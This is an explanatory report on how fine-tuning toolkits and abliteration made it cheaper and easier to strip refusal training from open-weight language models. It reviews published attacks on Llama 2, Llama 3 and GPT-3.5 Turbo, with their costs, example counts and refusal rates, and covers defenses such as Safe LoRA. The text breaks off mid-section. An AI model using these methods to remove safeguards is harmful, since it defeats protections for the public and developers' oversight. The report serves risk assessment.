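# Abliteration tools and fine-tuning toolkits: how removing AI safeguards came to need less expertise

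## What a model's safeguards are and what removing them demands

Chatbots refuse some requests, such as a request for help in building a weapon, because their developers trained them to refuse. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and anyone who has the file can edit the model so that it stops refusing. Two kinds of software have made this easier. Toolkits for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, spread from 2023. Tools for "abliteration", a community name for altering a model's internal numbers directly so that it stops refusing, followed in 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from downloadable models than from closed ones, though many users lack the skill or the incentive to do it. Better tools don't change the incentive, but they have reduced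 the skill needed for work that once took a specialist. Anyone assessing the risk therefore needs to know how much expertise the work still takes.

### Open weights

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose training data and code are also available, but removing refusals requires neither. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, in August 2026. British government testers estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight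 AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two open-weight models the company released in August 2025. The larger one has 116.8 billion weights arranged in 36 layers, which are stages of the calculation. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries each token through the layers as a list of 2,880 numbers. Each layer applies its own weights to the list and adds the result to it, number by number. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

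The numbers on that list are activations. A model's weights are stored in a file and stay the same from one use to the next, but its activations exist only while it is running and differ with every input. Researchers can therefore compare the activations for requests the model refuses with those for requests it answers. In 2024 some researchers used the difference, called the refusal direction, to decide which weights to edit.

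The file for the larger model takes up 60.8 GiB, less than some video games. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to produce the model, and anyone who downloads it benefits from that computing. It runs on a single data-centre GPU (the type of processor that AI models use) with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion weights, needs as little as 16 GB, which a good home computer has.

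### How refusal gets into the weights, and what stays behind

Developers train a chat model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. It can then continue almost any passage but has no settled habit of refusing requests. In post-training, developers give the model many kinds of requests and adjust its weights toward the responses they want, which are useful answers to most requests and refusals of some. For its two open models, OpenAI used a method it calls deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds.

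Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse some requests, which is stored in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets this tendency too, and can remove it by changing the weights that produce it. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model as the developer did, but on examples of compliance. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduced the computing power this takes by training a small add-on to each weight matrix and leaving the original weights fixed.

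Some of a company's safeguards are outside the model's weights. When someone uses a chatbot through the company's website, a separate program may check the request before the model receives it, another may check the answer, and staff can close the account of a customer who keeps making prohibited requests. OpenAI tells developers who build on its open models that some of them will have to add their own protections to match those in its products. Developers sometimes publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such external tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The user just leaves the filter off. The UK's AI Security Institute still sees value in safeguards this easy to disable, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated users.

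The main safeguard in a downloaded model is its trained tendency to refuse. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data also has a lasting effect, because removing a model's refusals does not give it facts it never learned. OpenAI filtered its pretraining data in this way, especially for hazardous biological knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, recommends such filtering, though it also calls safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, which is a little too strong.

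The evidence so far suggests that the tendency holds up poorly. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make removing them laborious.

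A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it restored the previous version for everybody. It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which according to Casper and colleagues had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Z.AI responded to this problem by having vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first and publishing the weights only after its safety evaluations.

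### Six inputs and five kinds of person

A hundred examples is a small amount of data, but data is not the only requirement. The same update describes reversal by people "with the technical skill to fine-tune models", and that skill has several parts.

To remove a model's refusals, a person must understand what to change in the model and why the change should work. They also need enough programming skill to load the model, alter it and save the result. Every method requires example data, either requests alone or requests paired with answers. The hardware must have enough memory for the model, and conventional fine-tuning takes much more memory than running it.

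The remaining two, judging the result and repairing damage, are easy to overlook, but they matter because tampering can harm a model's other abilities. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing how well models withstand this kind of alteration, counts tampering as successful if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general capabilities. Someone has to check both conditions, because a model that no longer refuses anything may answer dangerous questions confidently but wrongly, or may have become worse at arithmetic, and a few trial questions will not reliably reveal either fault. Repair means restoring the lost ability, usually by more training, without restoring the refusals.

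A new tool can reduce one requirement without changing the others. For example, if a program replaces code with a web form, the user no longer has to program but still has to judge whether the resulting model is any good.

One way to summarize the demands is to identify the least skilled kind of person who could remove the safeguards. Five tiers of skill are enough for this.

| Expertise tier | A person in it | What that person can do unaided |
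|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A doctoral student who studies the inner workings of language models | Devise a method and write the code for it from nothing |
| Machine-learning engineer | A developer who adapts models for a firm's customer-service desk | Apply a published method to a new model and find out why it failed |
| Hobbyist | An accountant who runs models on a gaming computer in the evenings | Run other people's code and make small changes to it |
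| Command-line user | A school's network administrator who has never trained a model | Install a program, type the commands in its instructions and make sense of an error message |
| Ordinary user | A student who knows AI only through chat apps | Download a file, click buttons and fill in a form |

The scale is descriptive and was made for this report without a survey of users, and many people fall between its tiers. Access to hardware doesn't depend on expertise in the same way, since a researcher without a large enough GPU is stuck while a network administrator with a credit card can rent one. Someone willing to accept a somewhat damaged model can also skip most of the judgement and all of the repair, which may lower the expertise needed by a tier or two.

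Tse and colleagues use their own scale, which has four types of actor. Ordinary users don't change the model's weights and rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) and other off-the-shelf tools. Skilled developers use public fine-tuning and model-editing tools on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model, and well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's. The scale works well for deciding which models are safe to release, because it separates attackers by the most they could extract from a model. It is less detailed at the bottom. It has no category between ordinary users and skilled developers for the hobbyist and the network administrator, for whom simpler tools make the most difference.

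Tests of open models also tend to measure what the most capable attackers could do. *TamperBench* assumes an attacker with full access to the weights, tries many attacks under optimised settings and records the greatest damage. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI attacked it with its own training software, which it describes as field-leading, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability. Worst-case tests like these are right for a developer about to release weights it cannot recall. But no novices took part, and the results an expert gets after searching for the best settings are poor evidence of what a hobbyist would get on a first attempt.

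Removing safeguards from very large models is difficult even for experts. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, and conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Any claim that removing safeguards has become easy therefore needs to specify the model's size.

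### Deskilling, cost and availability

Sociologists of work call the transfer of skill from a person to a system "deskilling". The idea comes mainly from Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman's main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Taylor ran a long series of experiments on machining metal, then required his machinists to follow instructions based on the results instead of using their own knowledge and experience. Braverman called this principle the "dissociation of the labor process from the skills of the workers". He called a second principle the "separation of conception from execution", meaning that one person plans the job and another carries it out.

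A turnkey abliteration tool, one that does the whole job on its default settings, fits the description quite well. Its author works out the method once, and its users can run it without understanding why it works. One difference is that Taylor's managers kept their knowledge from the workers to control them, whereas an author who publishes a tool's code lets any user study it. Braverman's critics, as John Bellamy Foster reports in his introduction to the 1998 edition, complain that he neglected "reskilling", the new skills that new systems call for. They have a point here too, because somebody has to write the tool and keep it working when developers release models with a different design.

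Computer security went through a similar change a generation earlier. *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002), a report from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, described how sophisticated attackers built scripts and toolkits that novices, whom insiders called "script kiddies", could use with a click of the mouse. Lipson's best-known chart shows attacks growing more sophisticated between 1980 and 2000 while the average intruder's knowledge falls. Its vertical axis runs only from "Low" to "High", so it is better read as expert opinion than as measurement. The center's caseload rose from 6 incidents in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001, but the Internet also grew enormously over those years, so the rise is weak evidence of the toolkits' effect. Lipson also described the life of a typical security flaw. A few experts exploit it, then widespread tools bring incidents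 to a peak, and finally warnings and patches from the software's maker reduce them. Open-weight models lack that last stage because their developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

In Taylor's factories, skill and cost fell together, as employers wanted. Charles Babbage had explained in 1832 that an owner who splits a job into parts can buy only the skill each part needs, and so pay lower wages. With software, skill and cost can change separately. MPack, a kit for breaking into computers through their web browsers, went on sale in 2006 for $500 to $1,000 with technical support included, so buyers spent money to get by with less expertise. OpenAI stored most of the weights of its open models at about four bits each, which lets the larger one fit on a single GPU. That cut the cost of the hardware but didn't reduce the skill needed to edit a model.

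The availability of models without safeguards is separate from the skill needed to make them. Tse and colleagues stress that low-resource users need not make difficult modifications themselves, because a more capable group can strip a model and release the altered version for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. That figure shows a large supply, but not how many people have the skill, since a few dozen engineers could have made all of the models and the people who download them haven't removed any safeguards themselves.

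## Removing refusals by fine-tuning in 2023 and early 2024

Many open chat models of early 2023 learned to refuse requests because their training data included refusals by ChatGPT. Their makers started from a base model, such as Meta's LLaMA, which had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on questions and answers they had collected from ChatGPT. In his May 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford compared this to a big brother teaching a little brother and described how he had avoided passing on the refusals.

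Hartford took the public dataset behind a chat model called WizardLM and deleted as many refusals as he could find, along with answers he considered biased. He then repeated WizardLM's training on the remaining data, starting from the same base model rather than editing the finished one. He accepted that public chatbots should refuse dangerous requests, but he wanted models that would help with a novel about evil people, and he thought software on his own computer should do what he told it.

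This method took little understanding, because anyone can see that a model trained on refusals will refuse. The data was free, but the programming and hardware were harder. Hartford rewrote a script that other people had made for a different model, rented four 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPUs, and trained his smallest model for about 26 hours. The job ran very slowly until he worked out, with help from friends, that it was moving back and forth between the GPU and the CPU. A bug then kept the finished model from saving properly, and he had to restart the training by hand several times. His post describes only one trial request, for insults, so he seems to have put little effort into testing the result. He had no damage to repair, since he was repeating a recipe that already produced a working chat model.

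Hartford describes himself as a software engineer with 25 years' experience, which puts him in or close to the machine-learning engineer's tier. His post describes the whole procedure, but one reader commented in French that they did not know enough to apply it. One comment is weak evidence, but the procedure also kept breaking, so it was not yet suitable for beginners.

The refusals in Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, came from Meta's own safety training rather than from ChatGPT. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, describes three kinds of safety training. Meta first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of safe answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the first one's answers and training favours high-scoring ones. Finally, it put a reminder to be safe and responsible before each prompt, collected the model's answers, and trained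 the model to answer the same way without the reminder. Hobbyists could still train the base version of Llama 2, which Meta also released, on filtered data. But anyone who wanted to keep the chat version's conversational skill had to fine-tune that version to override its refusals.

### Low-rank adaptation

Plain fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, which takes more memory than most people had. Besides the weights, the training software must store a gradient for each one (the direction and size of the change that would bring the model closer to the training examples), plus running averages of past gradients and of their squares. For the version of LLaMA with 65 billion weights, this takes more than 780 GB, according to Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024), or about the memory of ten GPUs of the kind Hartford rented.

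The paper *LoRA* (2021) introduced the cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Where a layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W, the add-on contributes a second, much smaller calculation:

h = Wx + BAx

Here h is the outgoing list, and A and B are two new matrices, the only ones that training changes. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A condenses the k incoming numbers to r numbers, and B expands those to the d numbers in the outgoing list. Whoever runs the training chooses r, the rank, and keeps it far smaller than d or k. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves as it did before. Training makes BA a correction to W. The user can then add BA to W permanently or keep A and B in a separate small file.

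The correction BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can't make every change a full update could, because it can move the output in only r independent directions. In practice this seems to matter little for a model that already has the abilities it needs. *LoRA* reports results as good as or better than those of full fine-tuning in tests on four language models.

A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns is an ordinary size in a model of 7 billion weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 of its numbers. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.78% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the bookkeeping at about three stored numbers for each number trained. For this matrix, that is roughly 393,000 with LoRA and 50 million with full fine-tuning.

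Total memory falls by much less than this, because the computer still has to hold W to calculate Wx. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 but cut GPU memory by only a factor of three.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers and Pagnoni, 2023) reduced the memory taken up by the frozen weights by quantizing them, which means storing each one with fewer bits. At the usual 16 bits, 65 billion weights fill 130 GB, but at 4 bits they fill about 33 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so QLoRA spaces those values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that a model's weights tend to have. It also compresses the scaling factors used in quantization and manages brief spikes in memory that would otherwise crash a training run. Training updates only the add-on matrices, which stay at higher precision. Dettmers and Pagnoni fine-tuned a model of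 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB GPU, and it performed as well on their tasks as one fine-tuned at 16 bits.

LoRA and QLoRA are general methods for adapting models to a task and were not designed to remove refusals. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* that research on LoRA was growing exponentially by 2024. People who wanted a model without safeguards benefited from this work without having to do it themselves.

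### A hundred examples

Four papers from October 2023 measured how much fine-tuning it took to undo a developer's safety training. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that 100 examples and one GPU-hour were enough. The team fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, including Llama 2-Chat, each on 100 pairs of harmful questions and answers. The models had 7 to 13 billion weights. The team then tested the original and altered models on 200 questions from three categories of misuse excluded from the training. The original models broke safety rules in 0% to 25.5% of their answers, and the altered models did so in 98% to 99.5%.

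Fine-tuning on fifty examples was enough to make Llama 2-Chat 13B comply with 93% of harmful requests. The examples were all in English, but the altered model complied nearly as often in Chinese and French. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell from 55.8 to 55.1.

Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the same model safe, far more than it took to remove its refusals. The most likely explanation is that the model could already answer and only had to be trained to stop refusing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded similarly from their own results that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

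Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning took one GPU-hour, but a hobbyist would have found it harder than that figure suggests. They fine-tuned every weight instead of using LoRA, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Keeping the dataset small also took work and judgement, because they drew its 100 examples from a pool of more than 23,000 machine-written pairs and checked the final hundred by hand.

Qi and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of responses with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% after ten examples and to about 80% after fifty.

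In one way, the attack on the closed model took the least skill of any in 2023, because OpenAI's computers did the training. The user uploaded a file and could adjust only the number of passes through it. But OpenAI can inspect what customers upload and change its service, and Qi and colleagues reported their findings to the company before publishing. Inspection can also miss an attack. In another experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but taught the model to be obedient. No screening tool they tried flagged the examples, yet the share of the model's answers that received the worst grade for harmfulness still reached 87.3%.

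### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on harmless public datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly consist of ordinary instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss pictures. One pass through each dataset raised the share of harmful instructions whose answers received the worst grade.

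| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. Mixing 500 examples of refusal into the Alpaca training data lowered the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its level before fine-tuning.

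These losses are much smaller than those caused by the deliberate attacks, and a model that fully complies with one harmful request in six is not much use to someone who wants reliable help. The losses matter more to well-meaning developers. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that adapts a safe model into a tutor for high-school students and trusts the original safeguards to hold. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* presented the same findings to policymakers in January 2024.

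LoRA may make accidental loss of safety more likely. In experiments on models that handle images as well as text, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that LoRA left a model less safe than full fine-tuning on the same data. The data turned out to contain some harmful samples, and LoRA seems to learn more readily from a small number of them. Removing those samples closed the gap between the two methods, but the models recovered only part of their original safety.

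In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu (2024) proposed a remedy that needs no extra data or training. It compares a developer's base model with the safety-trained version to find how safety training changed the weights, then adjusts the LoRA correction in selected layers to fit with those changes. Models stayed about as safe as the originals even after fine-tuning on purely malicious data. The developer of the tutoring program or a company that runs a fine-tuning service could use this method. Like a filter published alongside the weights, it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

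### From $200 to $2.50

Yang and colleagues had left larger models for later because their hardware was limited. By the end of the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, had removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model using one GPU. They combined LoRA with 8-bit quantization, so the 70 billion weights took up 70 to 80 GB. Their budget of under $200 covered renting the GPU and generating a synthetic set of harmful instructions and answers. Volkov later gave the size of the set as about 5,000 pairs.

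The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests in a test, and the altered one refused 5. A human annotator read the altered model's responses to look for refusals that an automatic search for stock phrases had missed. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense each rose by a hundredth, so the researchers found no sign of damage.

The same three researchers also worked on *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), which removed refusals in much the same way from the 13-billion-weight model, again for under $200. On a public set of 520 harmful instructions, refusals fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero when the model had three tries at each. The team also tested one of Hartford's filtered-data models, made from the base version of Llama 2 at the same size, which refused 13.26%. Fine-tuning the finished chat model on harmful examples therefore removed refusals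 more thoroughly than filtering refusals out of the training data, and contractors also rated the answers as more helpful. Scores on most general benchmarks fell slightly.

Gade and colleagues compared their $200 cost with the roughly $553,000 that Meta would have paid for the computing for Llama 2 13B at $1.50 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, Hartford's 26 hours on four GPUs would have cost about $156. An amateur could therefore already afford to remove refusals in spring 2023, at least from a small model.

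Researchers at Palisade Research have given different accounts of how the team kept the cost down. Gade and colleagues write that they stayed under $200 without LoRA or any similar technique, while Volkov lists the experiment as QLoRA. Gade and colleagues withheld their data and training method to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct.

Volkov repeated the exercise in 2024 on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models, using QLoRA and the two private datasets from the earlier papers. The 8-billion-weight model took 5 minutes on one A100 and cost less than $0.50. The 70-billion-weight model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The smaller model could also be fine-tuned in half an hour on a GPU that Google provides for free. Part of the speed came from Unsloth, one of the fine-tuning toolkits that were spreading by then. The result was an add-on file of under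 100 MB that anyone with a copy of Llama 3 could attach without training anything.

*Badllama 3* summarizes the trend as a fall from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and credits better algorithms. Computing time did fall, but the first figure is weak. Volkov estimated it by scaling up the time a Stanford team needed to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA to match the size of the largest. The Stanford team was training on harmless instructions, not removing safeguards, and Meta did not release LLaMA until February 2023. The models being compared also shrank, from 65 billion weights to 13 billion and then 8 billion. Llama 3 8B scores about as well as the largest LLaMA on a widely used test of knowledge, so an attacker in 2024 got similar ability with less computing. However, much of that reduction came from Meta's improvements to its models.

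Volkov describes the loss of ability as minimal, which was true on most tests, but on a set of school mathematics problems the smaller model fell from 76% to 68% and the larger from 92% to 87%. Volkov acknowledges that the measure of compliance records only whether a model tries to answer a harmful request, so even gibberish might count as success. The evidence for the quality of the answers was that they looked reasonable "to the naked eye". Gade and colleagues had evaluated responses more carefully. They hired three contractors to judge refusals without knowing which model had produced each response, and had a human evaluator rate how useful the answers were.

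### Who did the work

The experiments showed that removing refusals was cheap, but they provide much less evidence about how much skill it took. Yang and colleagues worked at two universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM, and Lermen and colleagues within a research programme on AI safety. All of them could choose a training method, prepare data for it, recognise a failed run and measure the results. Their budgets cover computing and sometimes data, but not their own time, which would have cost far more than $200.

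Volkov's work is not good evidence that many people could remove refusals, even though Volkov submitted it as a project for an AI alignment course that gave participants four weeks for the task. Volkov worked at Palisade and used ready-made datasets from the team that had done it before, which avoided one of the harder parts of the job, choosing and preparing the examples.

Hartford is better evidence that people outside research had the skill. Gade and colleagues also found versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Falcon without guardrails that other developers had already put online, and attributed them to "a small number of AI developers". People in the machine-learning engineer's tier were evidently doing this in 2023, and a determined hobbyist could perhaps have followed Hartford's instructions on a rented machine. None of the papers gave the task to a hobbyist or to someone who had never trained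 a model. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes removing guardrails as something that "used to take time and deep expertise". That slightly overstates the difficulty for the small models of 2023, which took an experienced engineer about a day of computing, with some crashes to deal with.

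## How fine-tuning toolkits replaced programming with forms and defaults

Most of the trouble Hartford had in May 2023 came from training software that ran slowly and failed to save the finished model, and little of it came from refusals. A company training a model to answer customers' emails would have had the same problems. Programmers wrote toolkits to deal with them, mainly for users like this. But training software processes all examples the same way, so the toolkits work just as well with harmful examples.

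### Seven jobs in a training run

By early 2023, two libraries (collections of code for other programs to use) already handled the mathematics of LoRA. PEFT, from 2022, attaches the add-on matrices to a model. TRL, from 2020, runs the training, including methods that learn from people's preferences between answers. Newer toolkits still use both. In early 2023, users had to write the program that called these libraries, and it had to do seven things.

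The program first had to format the training examples. A chat model reads a conversation as one long string of text, in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Each family of models has its own arrangement of markers, called a chat template. A model trained with the wrong template learns to respond to text in a different format from what its users will send. If the training data lacks the marker for the end of an answer, the model may not learn to stop. The program usually also had to make the model learn only from the answers, not the questions.

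Next, the program had to load the model, which meant matching it with the right code, the right tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens) and a number format the GPU could handle. Then it had to fit everything into memory, using quantization or other techniques that didn't always work together. The person also had to choose training settings such as the learning rate, which is how far each step moves the weights. If the rate is too low, the model hardly changes, and if it is too high, training can ruin the model.

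Three jobs remained. A program that used several GPUs had to divide the work among them. It also had to save its progress regularly, so that a crash would not erase many hours of training. Finally, it had to export the result, which for LoRA usually meant merging the add-on into the original weights and converting the merged weights to a format that ordinary chat programs could open.

Some mistakes on this list stop the program, but others only make the model worse, and those are harder for a beginner to find. Hugging Face, in *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), calls dataset format the most common source of failed training runs. Getting the format right is routine work that software does well.

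### Axolotl

Axolotl, which was in circulation by 2023, replaced the program with a configuration file, a plain text file in which the user names the model, the dataset, the training method and the settings. Axolotl reads the file and does the programming. According to its makers' description, *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework*, one file now covers preparing the data, training, evaluation, quantization and running the finished model. Axolotl can also divide a job among several GPUs or machines. Its makers supply it as a package with all its parts installed, which spares users the often frustrating work of installing them.

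A configuration file is easier to share than a script. People can reuse a file that worked for someone else without understanding most of its lines, so everyone can draw on one user's judgement about settings. This fits Braverman's separation of conception from execution fairly well, except that nobody manages the people who carry out the work.

Early versions of Axolotl did not cover much. An early readme has a grid of nine model families against seven training features. Only LLaMA has a tick in every column, and 16 of the 63 boxes contain a question mark, presumably because nobody had tried the combination. The list of supported models is now much longer, and a copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Mistral's models, and others that handle images and sound. The hardware needs are moderate. *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework*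 specifies an AMD GPU or an Nvidia GPU of the Ampere generation or later. The Ampere generation includes many gaming cards as well as the A100s that Hartford rented.

Users who work through the file can ignore the underlying program only until something breaks. Husain (2024), in *How To Debug Axolotl*, recalled finding the toolkit difficult to debug when he started contributing to it, and wrote a guide for other developers that became part of the official documentation. A user who cannot read code would not get far with that guide. Axolotl therefore suited the hobbyist on the scale above better than anyone with less expertise.

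### Unsloth

Unsloth, which Daniel and Michael Han published in 2023, began as a way to reduce the computation and memory needed for training. After each batch of examples, training software works backwards through the model to calculate how the weights should change. Unsloth replaced the standard code for this step in LoRA training with code that needs fewer calculations. It advertises training twice as fast with 70% less GPU memory and no loss of accuracy, while *Deploying LLMs with Hugging Face Jobs* gives the memory saving as about 60%. Both figures are Unsloth's own, and the saving presumably depends on the model and on what Unsloth is compared with, but developers of other toolkits thought the code good enough to include.

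Volkov reported that, thanks partly to Unsloth, a free GPU from Google was enough to remove the refusals of the smaller Llama 3 model. Google offers these GPUs through Colab, a service that runs notebooks. A notebook is a web page containing blocks of code, each with a button beside it, so a person can run a job that somebody else has programmed by pressing the buttons in order. People working with a small model no longer had to own or rent hardware and had little to install, though they still saw the code.

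Unsloth later replaced the code with an interface as well. It describes its Studio as a "no-code web UI" for training, running and exporting models on the user's own computer. The toolkit can build a dataset from PDFs, spreadsheets and Word documents, and it can save the finished model in the formats that home chat programs use. A desktop version for Mac, Windows and Linux followed in August 2026. A write-up on hunted.space, which collects Product Hunt launches, recommends it for people who like local models but don't want a "weekend setup project". According to the write-up, users can train models without opening a terminal.

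For ordinary users, this is the biggest change so far, but it does not give their computer more memory. DebuggerCafe's *Getting Started with Unsloth Studio* reports that training in Studio kept running out of memory, so it trains a small model with separate code and brings it into Studio afterwards. Someone who chose Studio because they can't program would have had to stop there or find a better computer.

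### LLaMA-Factory

LLaMA-Factory had a form before Unsloth's Studio did. In *LlamaFactory*, a paper mostly from Beihang University, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that researchers kept publishing efficient ways to fine-tune models, but nobody had made them work together across different models. Their toolkit supports more than 100 models. Users can run it with typed commands or through a web page called LlamaBoard, where they fill in a form, start the training and watch a graph of the model's error.

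The toolkit does most of the seven jobs automatically. It converts datasets from several common layouts into one standard layout and selects the model's chat template. It finds the layers that need add-on matrices, picks a number format to suit the GPU, and can use another library to spread the work over several GPUs. LlamaBoard fills in most settings with default values, which Zheng and colleagues recommend for most users, and shows a preview of the dataset so that the user can check it. The page comes in English, Russian and Chinese.

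The paper also has useful measurements of memory, because the team ran different training methods on the same 40 GB GPU.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 17.1 GB | 38.7 GB | did not fit |
| LoRA | 7.9 GB | 16.3 GB | 30.1 GB |
| QLoRA | 5.2 GB | 7.5 GB | 12.6 GB |

With QLoRA, a gaming computer could train a model of the size that Qi and colleagues had attacked, and a good gaming computer could train the 13-billion-weight model. The text of the paper states that the toolkit reduces memory use to 0.6 bytes per weight, but the measurements in the table come to about twice that or slightly less for the two Llama models, perhaps because they also include the model's activations during training. In tests on summarizing news and writing advertisements, LoRA and QLoRA mostly did as well as full fine-tuning or better, so users seem to lose little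 by choosing them.

Zheng and colleagues report that the toolkit had more than 25,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to bookmark software they like, and that people had used it to build hundreds of models on Hugging Face. Researchers were still using it in 2026, when one team made it the only training software its AI agents were allowed to use.

LlamaBoard made fine-tuning accessible to people who can use a command line but can't program. Once the toolkit is installed, they need only a browser and don't have to choose most of the settings. For a routine job, they can accept every default without knowing why it was chosen.

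### Hosted services and coding agents

Users of a hosted fine-tuning service, such as the OpenAI one that Qi and colleagues attacked, don't need their own hardware either, because the provider does the training on its computers. For open-weight models, Hugging Face has a service that rents out GPUs by the job. In December 2025 it combined this service with coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs for a user, and published instructions and scripts that show an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code how to train a model.

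The user types a sentence that names a model and a dataset. The agent checks the data format, chooses a GPU, estimates the time and price, and asks for approval before spending money. It submits the job, reports on progress when asked, and helps with errors. In the tutorial's example, training a model with 0.6 billion weights takes about 20 minutes and costs about thirty cents. Hugging Face concludes that this turns a specialized skill into "something you can do through conversation".

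That is mostly fair for small models, although the user has to open an account, create an access token and install the instructions with typed commands before the conversation can start. The tutorial also contradicts itself about size, first saying that the service handles models of up to 70 billion weights and later that it is unsuitable for models of 7 billion or more. A reader pointed this out in the comments and asked which was correct. If the lower limit is correct, the service excludes most of the models whose misuse people worry about.

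Other toolkits also have instructions written for AI agents. Nous Research's *Axolotl Skill* packages Axolotl's documentation as instructions for the company's Hermes agent, and Unsloth has a guide to using its software with Hugging Face's service. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* page, where Claude Code users can install the Hugging Face instructions, shows 34,575 installs. Training is one of eight skills in that package, so far fewer people may have trained a model with it.

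### How well agents train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of agents at this work. Each agent received a small base model, one GPU and internet access, but no training code or data. It had ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test, such as school mathematics or programming.

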